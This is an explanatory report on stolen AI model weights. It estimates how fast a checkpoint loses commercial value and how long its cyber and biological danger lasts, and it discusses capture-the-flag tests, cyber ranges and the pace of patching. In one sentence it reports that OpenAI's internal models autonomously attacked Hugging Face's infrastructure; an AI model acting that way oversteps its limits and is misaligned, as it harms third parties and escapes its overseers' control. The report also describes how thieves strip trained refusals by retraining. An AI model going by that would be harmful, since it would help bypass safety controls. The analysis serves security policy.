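# Stolen AI model weights: falling commercial value and lasting danger

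## What is stolen when model weights are stolen

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that hold its abilities. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Training is the expensive part, because the developer has to adjust the weights on thousands of specialised chips until the outputs are good. The trained weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, which can run to terabytes for frontier models (those at or near the highest general ability when released). Anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer.

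A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. Theft is a problem for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the checkpoints of their best models private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A checkpoint loses most of its market value within months, as newer models are released, but a stolen copy keeps every ability it had when it was stolen, including any that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

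In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, explained that it studied weights before a developer's other assets because the money spent on training, the data and the engineering all go into producing them. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of a word), so the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

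The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of the network before training. RAND thought neither would be much of an obstacle. Many employees have to know the architecture, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. The need for computing power does somewhat limit who could use the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them. The same should hold for stolen models of that size.

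### Why safeguards do not survive theft

A developer that sells access to a model runs it on computers the developer controls, so it can monitor every request and close the account of someone who asks for help with a nerve agent. It can do neither once a thief is running a stolen copy on other machines.

Trained refusals fail for a different reason, which is that whoever holds the weights can change them. Developers train a model further to make it decline dangerous requests, so the refusals are in the weights and the thief receives them too, but can then remove them. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, said the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model had already shown that such guardrails do not hold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a malicious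 user can retrain the model for a harmful task, undo the earlier safety training, or remove the parts of the code that block harmful uses. Tse and colleagues note that one version without safeguards can circulate to a large number of people, so not every thief has to repeat the work.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data has a better chance of working, because the model never properly develops the dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this method resisted malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, with some possible loss of useful ability. They also cite OpenAI's report that maliciously retrained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The method suits knowledge that few customers pay for, such as how to handle dangerous pathogens, but not cyber skills. Developers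 sell models that find software flaws for engineers to fix, and an attacker can use the same skill.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

When weights become public, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is a real barrier to casual users, but people who have already downloaded the files can keep them or post them elsewhere, and no one can remove every copy. A quiet theft by a single group may leave only one copy outside the owner's control. The owner still cannot reliably undo the theft, because nobody can check whether a thief who returns or deletes that copy has made another.

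The developer also cannot fix flaws in a stolen copy, as it can in a hosted model, where one fix reaches all users at once. So it cannot restore containment (keeping every copy of a checkpoint from people not authorised to hold it) once containment has failed.

### Whether the age of the model matters

In the August 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the arrival of the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights. He answered that it depends on what the attacker wants them for, or on what the defender is worried about. He accepted that age is relevant in strategic competition, where the issue is which countries have the most capable models for economic progress, but added that a theft might still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more concerned about misuse. If an evaluation showed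 that a model could help someone do serious harm, he did not care that the company had a better one a few months later, because "still someone can abuse it to do something terrible."

A model's competitive value depends on how it ranks against other models, so a country that wants the best model falls behind when a rival releases a better one. Its value for misuse depends on whether it is capable enough for the task. If a group has a model good enough to help it shut down a particular power grid, the release of a better model elsewhere does not make the group's model less capable.

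Nevo's answer on misuse is right that the stolen model stays as capable as it was, but it leaves out how the harm the model adds can shrink. Two years later, the grid's operator may have repaired the flaws that the model could once find, and the group may be able to download an equally good model for free. Either change would mean that the stolen copy adds less to what the group can do. Nevo was also speaking conditionally. In 2024 he thought it unclear whether language models could yet be a game changer for biological work.

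### Four quantities

People tend to use one word, "value" or "risk", for four quantities that behave differently:

- **Stored ability** is what the checkpoint can do under fixed test conditions. It stays constant because the numbers do.
- **Commercial value** is the future profit the owner can expect from having sole control of the checkpoint.
- **Usefulness to a thief** is how far the copy serves the thief's own purpose. It depends on the target, and on elicitation, which means getting more ability out of fixed weights through tools, prompting, further training or more computing time.
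- **Marginal risk** is the harm a stolen checkpoint adds beyond what attackers could do with tools they can already get.

Suppose a criminal group steals a checkpoint on the day of its release and wants to use it to break into company networks. The figures here are illustrative, and the network counts are out of 100 similar companies.

| | At release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
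| Stored ability (score on a fixed test) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Commercial value to the owner | $1 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| Usefulness to the thief (networks it can enter with the stolen copy) | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Networks it could enter with freely available tools | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Marginal risk (extra networks) | 10 | 15 | 0 |

During the first year, the group improves the software around the model faster than the companies improve their defences. The copy becomes more useful to the group, while the model's value to its owner falls by four fifths. Marginal risk also rises, because the free tools improve more slowly. In the second year, someone releases a public equivalent, an open-weight model that matches the checkpoint in the dangerous ability at issue. Marginal risk then falls to zero, even though the stolen copy is at its most useful.

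The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If no public equivalent had appeared and the free tools had stayed at their one-year level, the marginal risk after two years would have been 20 networks, double the figure at release. If the companies had patched thoroughly, the 40 in the last column might have been 5. None of this shows up in the price or in a test of the model itself. Tse and colleagues point out that a change in a model's surroundings can alter its risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same.

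Marginal risk is a poor measure of how dangerous things have become overall, because the 40 companies are harmed even when the marginal risk is zero. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large total. In the example, a group with only free tools has gone from 10 networks to 40. Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding how much to spend on guarding a particular file, since guarding the file cannot prevent harm that would happen without it.

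### The record of thefts so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible because, as far as anyone knows, each leak came from a person with permitted access who passed on a file that its owner was hardly guarding. Nevo described both leaks in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. When Llama leaked in 2023, Meta was giving it to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. The French company Mistral had, by its chief executive's account, distributed a model called Miqu quite openly to clients before a client's employee uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2024.

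The finding appears still to hold in early December 2026, although some of this year's incidents could be mistaken for weight theft. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's own models autonomously attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. An attack by models is different from a theft of their weights. In October criminals twice breached Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data" among what they reached. The last item is too vague to confirm a theft of frontier weights.

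Distillation is different from stealing weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", whose weights never leave their owner. Campaigns disclosed in February 2026 did this through fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a US government warning that named six China-based companies engaged in distillation. Such firms end up with an imitation of uncertain quality rather than the checkpoint itself, which a thief would have.

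No theft of a closely guarded frontier model has been publicly confirmed. This is good evidence that nobody has stolen one and published it, because people would soon notice. It is much weaker evidence against a theft by a state that kept the copy to itself, because public confirmation requires the victim to notice the theft and then admit it. Nevo's main example in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris was the SolarWinds hack, in which a group that investigators link to Russian intelligence got into more than 200 chosen organisations, including the Pentagon, and went undetected for an estimated 14 months. He added that companies often play down such losses, and that very little is certain about what the most capable attackers can do.

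### What the owner of a checkpoint has to decide

The protection a checkpoint needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described the lowest as often a single person with several days and up to $1,000 to spend, and the highest as a state operation that might involve thousands of people and a billion dollars. Employees can also leak the weights. If 50 employees can read the full weights and the company is 98 per cent sure of each, by Nevo's arithmetic there is only about a 36 per cent chance that none of them leaks (0.98^50). This assumes that employees act independently, which would not hold if some shared a grievance or ideology, but it shows why cutting the number of people with access matters so much.

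*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) argues that developers face state attackers no company can handle alone, and it calls for public investment in security measures that a single firm cannot justify commercially. Bengio and colleagues expect some of these measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, to take years. By then, a current checkpoint would have lost most of its market value. A developer choosing these measures is therefore partly protecting models it has not trained yet.

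The containment period is how long the developer must protect a checkpoint at a stated level. A developer who bases it on commercial value will measure it in months, but one who bases it on marginal risk has to estimate when public equivalents or better defences will have made a stolen copy redundant. That date may differ for the cyber and biological abilities in the same file.

A model's weights may still exist after its owner retires it (withdraws it from sale). They no longer bring in money, but somebody has to pay to guard them. The owner can store, delete or publish the weights, and only storing them leaves the other two options open.

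## Estimating how fast a checkpoint loses commercial value

A developer that ties the containment period to commercial value needs to know how fast that value falls. Frontier weights have no market price, so the estimate has to start from something observable, such as a model's revenue. The developer works out how long that quantity takes to halve, then corrects for whatever else changed in the meantime.

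Two observations of the same quantity are enough for a half-life:

half-life = time between observations × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier value ÷ later value)

In the invented example of the criminal group, the checkpoint's value fell from $1 billion to $200 million in the first year, a half-life of about five months. In the second year it fell tenfold, a half-life of 3.6 months. A single half-life may therefore not fit the whole period over which a model loses value, and the developer should recalculate it as new figures come in.

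This month's revenue can stand in for future profit if profit falls at a steady rate, because the profit still to come then falls at the same rate. It is misleading when the owner has set a date for withdrawing the model, since hardly any future profit is left the day before, however well the model is selling.

### Revenue by model age

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and two analysts used its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to report how much revenue came from recent models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, wrote that more than 80 per cent of current revenue came from models six months old or less. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, gives the period as the third quarter, when more than 80 per cent of revenue came from "models released within the preceding six months". He adds that about 80 per cent of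 first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. Such customers can usually move to a newer model without waiting for a contract to end.

Anthropic is growing so fast that a model's share of revenue can fall sharply even if the model earns as much as before. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives $1.16 billion as the revenue for the first half of 2025. If the models on sale then had earned the same amount a year later, they would have made up only 7 per cent of the $16.3 billion, despite having lost no value. It would therefore be a mistake to read the shares above as an 80 per cent fall in value over six months, which would be a half-life of 2.6 months.

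### Correcting for growth

The remedy is to compare dollars instead of shares. The research firm Sacra gives Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion. Take the models that Anthropic had released by the end of March, all of which were at least six months old by the end of September. They earned the whole $4.731 billion of the first quarter. Had they kept earning that amount, their share of third-quarter revenue would have been 27.9 per cent. Any lower share means a real decline:

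| Older models' share of third-quarter revenue | Their revenue | Change since first quarter | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.9% | $4.73 billion | none | no decline |
| 20% | $3.39 billion | −28% | 12.5 months |
| 15% | $2.54 billion | −46% | 6.7 months |
| 10% | $1.70 billion | −64% | 4.1 months |

If new models account for "more than 80 per cent", older ones account for less than 20 per cent. A company keen to show how well its new products sell would probably have written "more than 90 per cent" if it could, so the older models' share is likely between 10 and 20 per cent. That puts the half-life between four months and a little over a year. Even a little over a year is a fast decline for an asset that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is nearly five times slower than the uncorrected figure.

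The range is still uncertain. A model released in late March would have earned almost nothing in the first quarter and perhaps the most in the second, so its fall from the peak would be steeper than the table shows. The decline could also be smaller, depending on how the 80 per cent figure defines "new". If the six months count back from each sale rather than from the end of the quarter, a model released in February was still "new" in July. The older group is then smaller, and the right starting point is closer to the revenue of the last quarter of 2025, which was $2.04 billion by Sacra's annual figures. Older models that went from $2.04 billion to $3.39 billion would have gained revenue, so on that reading the 80 per cent figure is compatible with no decline.

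A checkpoint can also lose revenue to its developer's own newer model. When Anthropic releases a new model, many customers switch to it from the old one, and Anthropic keeps their money. The old checkpoint is then worth to Anthropic only the profit it adds beyond what the new model would earn alone, which can be much less than the old model's revenue. The developer therefore partly sets the half-life through its release schedule. If it postponed the next model by six months, and rivals did not fill the gap, the current checkpoint would hold its value for longer.

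### Traffic, rankings, prices and retirement dates

Other measures give shorter or longer times. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models have a half-life of six weeks in traffic data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If usage halved with every six weeks of a model's age, about 5 per cent of usage would go to models older than six months, whereas perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that old. Web developers probably switch faster than, say, a bank that must approve each model before its staff can use it. Traffic counts also need the same correction for growth.

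Outsiders can more easily track how long a model stays the best. The widely reported median of seven weeks appeared in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which credits Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the original analysis on 8 July. The analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that period, at just over three months.

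A model that loses first place does not lose half its sales that day, so seven weeks is not a half-life. The new leader's margin is often small. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead this autumn, it scored 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable was still ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164, so a software company had little reason to switch. By 23 October, Astra was sharing first place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

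Sales do not follow the rankings closely either, because customers also look at the price. Ramp, a credit card company, estimates AI model use from the bills of 70,000 businesses. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its figures for spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Of that spending, 28.0 per cent went to Opus 4.8 and 8.3 per cent to Sonnet 4.6, with the Fable model only third. He thinks Fable's cost has made it less popular.

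PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. This may be consistent with the seven-week figure, since a model can fall to second or third place and stay close to the best for much longer.

The lowest price at which anyone sells a given level of performance is a more direct sign of the competition an old model faces. The owner of an old checkpoint at that level has to match the price or lose the customers who care about little else. A price that falls fourfold a year halves every six months, and one that falls tenfold a year halves every 3.6 months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a report that found these prices falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. Kedrosky expects developers to find it harder to charge a premium even for their latest models, because models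 are becoming more alike.

In Epoch AI's benchmark records, for example, Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024) scores 41 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash, a low-cost model that scored 40 per cent, twelve weeks after Claude 3 Sonnet came out.

A model's price and its commercial value can fall at different rates, because customers buy more when prices fall. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, simulated an AI market in which a 1 per cent price cut led customers to buy 1.42 per cent more tokens, so total spending rose. But an old model gets only part of that extra business, and its profit can fall faster than its price. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a batch of tokens that costs $4 to produce. If the price halves to $5 while better chips bring the cost down to $3, the profit on each batch falls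 from $6 to $2.

Retirement dates are easy to check but hard to interpret. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet a few weeks before the writer Robin Sloan discussed it in *What's an old AI model worth?* at the end of August 2025. The model had been on sale for a little under 18 months, and for most of that time a cheap rival had matched it on GPQA. By the end, xAI's Grok 4 was scoring 87 per cent on the same test. The implied half-life depends on how far revenue has fallen when the owner withdraws the model. If revenue has fallen to a tenth of its peak, 18 months on sale means a half-life of 5.4 months. If it has fallen to a hundredth, the half-life is 2.7 months. Developers can also withdraw a model early to free its chips for a newer one.

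For a current frontier model, then, a reasonable range is four months to a year. This estimate is based mainly on one company's revenue in two unusual quarters. The figure is likely lower where customers can switch easily, and higher where they have long contracts or slow approval procedures.

### Why an unchanged model loses value

Zhang and Zhang also argue that an unchanged model loses value as its rivals improve, because customers care about how it compares with them.

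The model starts with a customer who picks one developer. The customer scores each developer as follows and takes the highest:

score = θ × ln(ability) − price + personal taste

The parameter θ measures how much customers care about ability. Adding up many customers with different tastes gives each developer's market share:

share = ability^θ × e^(−price) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all developers

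A developer's market share depends on its ability relative to its competitors', so if every developer doubles its ability, the shares stay the same. Four developers with equal ability and equal prices would each have 25 per cent of the market. With the paper's value of 2.5 for θ, if three of them improve by 20 per cent and the fourth doesn't improve, the fourth's share drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × 1.2^2.5), or about 17 per cent, even though its model gives the same answers as before.

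Zhang and Zhang then find that the value to a developer of a little more ability is proportional to θ × share × (1 − share) ÷ ability. For the developer that stood still, share × (1 − share) falls from 0.188 to 0.144, so a little more ability is now worth 23 per cent less to it. The paper presents this as a general result, but the proof covers only developers with less than half the market, because above one half, share × (1 − share) rises as the share falls. A dominant developer would still lose revenue to an improving rival, but this argument does not show it.

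The yearly rate at which this worth declines is the depreciation rate. Zhang and Zhang approximate it near a state in which all developers improve at the same pace:

depreciation = d0 + d1 × frontier growth + d2 × gap to the leader

| Term | Meaning | Value in the paper | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | Wear on servers and upkeep of software | 0.08 a year | Assumed |
| Frontier growth | Yearly growth in the best ability that technology allows | 0.10 | Assumed |
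| d1 | Loss of value for each unit of frontier growth | About 2.8 | Derived as 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), with assumed values for θ and for N, the number of developers |
| Gap to the leader | Logarithm of the leader's ability divided by the developer's own; zero for the leader | Varies | Result of the simulation |
| d2 | Extra loss for each unit of gap | 0.6 | Chosen to match how fast models such as GPT-3 lost customers |

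The formula's form and the expression for d1 come from the assumptions about how customers choose, but the numerical values are mostly inputs. The term d0 hardly belongs in the sum for a single checkpoint, because weights do not wear out.

The paper's numbers are inconsistent. With the derived d1, a leader that stops improving should lose about 37 per cent of its value a year (0.08 + 2.875 × 0.10). In the simulation the leader declines by 23 per cent a year, which the authors count as confirmation, but their prediction of 23 per cent uses 1.5 for d1. They also report that the leader's market share fell from 25 per cent to almost nothing within three years, but at 23 per cent a year it would still have been about 12 per cent. Because the simulation is built from the same equations as the prediction, agreement between them would be little evidence about real markets.

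Both rates are also far too slow for the market of 2026. They imply half-lives of about two and three years, while Anthropic's revenue suggests four months to a year. The assumed frontier growth of 10 per cent is probably too low. If we leave out d0 and the gap but keep the derived d1, frontier growth would have to be roughly 23 per cent a year to give a one-year half-life, and 70 per cent to give a four-month one. Nobody can check these figures directly, because the paper's "ability" has no agreed unit. The formula is therefore better for reasoning about changes than for predicting a half-life. For example, if frontier growth doubles, the part of the decline that depends on it should double too.

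Some evidence suggests that a model's commercial value depends on its ability relative to rivals. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links this slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with others in practical use. Users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with Fable's data retention and claims that the season was slow, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of better rivals.

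### Whether the value reaches zero

Under Zhang and Zhang's market-share formula, any model with some ability keeps some customers, because tastes differ. A model with a tenth of the ability of each of three equal rivals, at the same price, would still have about 0.1 per cent of the market. Zhang and Zhang also write that a large enough gap could drive the value of an inferior model to zero. Their formula does not quite imply this, but because keeping a model on sale costs money, the owner's profit can reach zero while a few people would still pay.

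Some of those people have good reasons. Sloan argues that a model keeps some value even when a free one matches it on most benchmarks, because each model has its own character. He still uses a couple of five-year-old models whose output he prefers, and he compares models to films, which also cost a great deal to make. A business may stay with an old model because, for example, it has tested its software only with that version.

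This kind of customer loyalty can add less to the value of a checkpoint than to the value of the company. PitchBook argues that Anthropic's real advantage is Claude Code, a programming tool with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue, which customers have built into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. PitchBook expects the cost of switching away to outlast any lead on benchmarks. But Anthropic can put a new model behind Claude Code at any time, after which the old checkpoint brings in no revenue from the customers who stay.

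Sloan also tried to price the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. He was sure that Anthropic could sell them for more than $100,000 but less than $100 million, and any figure in between seemed plausible to him. That thousandfold range is too wide to be much of a valuation, but it shows how little anyone knows about the value of a retired model.

The sale price of a retired model's weights also differs from commercial value as defined here. A buyer would be paying for a copy that is expensive to run, and the sale would end Anthropic's sole control of the weights. Anthropic would have to add to its asking price whatever it might lose by letting others study the file, so it could reasonably refuse an offer far above anything the retired model could still earn.

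### What the weights are worth to a thief

A theft may leave the owner's revenue almost untouched. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of motives that he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee doubts that even a state could profit by selling public access to a stolen model. It would lack the computing infrastructure and economies of scale to compete on price. The owner could also recognise the model, for instance by training it in advance to respond to a secret passphrase. Publishing the weights would be worse for the owner, because established hosting companies could then offer the same model without having paid to train it.

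A thief might also gain design secrets. Banerjee thinks that weights reveal little beyond a model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents. A thief might then get trade secrets by asking the model for them. One of his readers doubted that this would work, but thought that the file format might reveal more of the design and that the weights might hold clues to the training data. Neither man tested these opinions. The value of such secrets need not fall at the same pace as the model's sales. A developer that is two years behind can still benefit from a training method that is worth little to a rival with a better one.

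The remaining potential buyer is one who cannot get a better model, such as a government that American developers refuse to serve. Banerjee imagines states paying $100 million or more, but gives reasons to doubt it. Such a buyer could not make money from public access either, would learn little about how to build the next model, and could download an open-weight model instead. He estimates that open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, though Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The buyer's price therefore depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best one it can already use. For a model like Claude 3 Sonnet in late 2026, that difference should be close to zero.

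The difference is largest before a model goes on sale, when the checkpoint has earned its owner nothing from customers. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model that its developer is still using only internally, if it speeds up AI research. He gives the hypothetical example of a GPT-8 that makes such research five times faster, which could let a country that is behind catch up or overtake. A half-life counted from the release date leaves out this period, so a developer worried about rivals should count from the day the first usable checkpoint exists.

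## Judging a checkpoint's cyber danger now and later

A checkpoint loses commercial value as rivals improve, but it becomes less dangerous in cyberattacks mainly because the people who run the targeted systems fix the weaknesses it can find. An evaluator therefore has to measure what the checkpoint can do now and estimate how quickly those weaknesses will be fixed.

Attackers often get into a computer through a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software's makers never intended. An exploit is a working method for using a flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

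### What the checkpoint can do today

Since a thief can remove a model's refusals, the evaluator should test the checkpoint without them.

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave such exercises to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected defenders. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

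Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. It could exploit hardly any of them. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's technical report on Mythos, describes a test of exploitation alone, in which the model received 50 kinds of crash in Firefox 147 and had five attempts to turn each into an exploit. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) relays Anthropic's comparison of the two models on the same browser version, in which Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos's ability to build exploits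 and combine them into complete attacks.

A complete attack takes many steps, so evaluators also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. The AI Security Institute built a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

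Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A thief can also try again. At a true rate of 30 per cent, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5), if the attempts are independent and no failure alerts the victim.

The AI Security Institute later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done. A developer should therefore test the exact file it is guarding, because a result for another checkpoint with the same product name may be too low or too high.

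Neither range had security staff watching the network. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled solved the range in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

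The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zero Energy had no security team either, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. These results are strong evidence that a stolen copy of either Astra model could take over a network that nobody is watching closely, but much weaker evidence that it could take over the network of a bank with a security team on duty all night.

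Comparing models with human experts gives a scale that does not depend on one practice network. The AI Security Institute estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of short tasks, and has timed real experts on over a third of them. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models. At that pace, the best model a year from now would manage tasks nearly six times as long (2^(12/4.7)) as those a stolen checkpoint of today's best model could manage.

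Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of Mythos's ability. The institute also allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over the years. It allowed 100 million on the ranges, and Mythos was still improving at that limit. A thief can use as many tokens as he can pay for, which is a reason to treat published scores as underestimates of what the weights can do.

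### Why the danger should fade

Defenders can use the same ability. If they find a flaw first and everyone installs the patch, an attacker with an equally good model can no longer exploit it. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos for this purpose, through Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software by the end of September.

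Mozilla's Firefox 148, for example, fixed 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* then announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 more, which an early version of Mythos had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) includes one flaw that automated testing tools had missed for years. An attacker could use some of the 271 flaws only in combination with others, so there were fewer than 271 separate ways into a computer. Defenders can sometimes block an attack that combines several flaws by fixing just one of them.

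How much this reduces the danger depends on two shares:

remaining openings = 1 − (share of flaws fixed × share of machines patched)

Suppose defenders fix 90 per cent of the flaws that a stolen model could exploit, and the patches reach 80 per cent of machines. If each flaw on each machine counts as one opening, the thief keeps 28 per cent of the openings. If the patches reach only half the machines, he keeps 55 per cent. Even if a better model helped defenders fix every flaw, he would still keep 50 per cent.

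Defenders can move to a newer model, which gives them an advantage over a thief with an old checkpoint. The thief can improve the tools around his copy and train it further, but he always starts from the same weights. According to daily.dev's summary, a post by Anthropic argues that attackers may gain during a transition and defenders in the long run. The case that defenders will win is considerably stronger against a thief with a two-year-old checkpoint than against attackers who always have the latest model.

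### What slows the fading

After a flaw is found, people still have to check the report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. According to the same summary by daily.dev, over 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched at the time of Anthropic's April post. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October that became known as "Black October" and strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

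The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. When it announced Mythos, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within about a month of the announcement, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

Companies then have to install the patch. Most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often delay for good reasons. A hospital may need to check that an update will not crash its systems, and many updates require downtime. Attackers can be much faster. Digital Today cites a Google report that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure. Attackers used a flaw in another program,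 Marimo, less than 10 hours after disclosure.

Some equipment never gets a patch, because its maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, or because nobody can switch it off for long enough to install one. An old model stays as dangerous to such a machine as it was until the owner replaces the machine or disconnects it from the network. The attacker may be able to use a known flaw instead of finding a new one. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and devices, and had built 948 working exploits (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

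Patches also don't stop attacks that need no software flaw. Hive Security cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in through a flaw in 31 per cent of cases. That was the most common way in, but more than two thirds of breaches began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords. An old model that can write a convincing message to an employee will become less useful to attackers only as people and login systems get harder to fool.

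Meanwhile programmers keep writing new software, with new flaws in it. A simple model shows the effect:

flaws next month = flaws this month × (1 − share removed) + new flaws

Suppose a stolen checkpoint can exploit 100 flaws in a company's software. Each month, defenders remove 20 per cent of them, and new code adds five more that the model can exploit. The total falls to 45 after six months and 30 after a year, then levels off at 25 (5 ÷ 0.20). Someone who calculated a half-life from the first six months would expect the danger to disappear, but a quarter of it would remain indefinitely. To lower that floor, defenders have to remove flaws faster or check new code with a good model before they release it.

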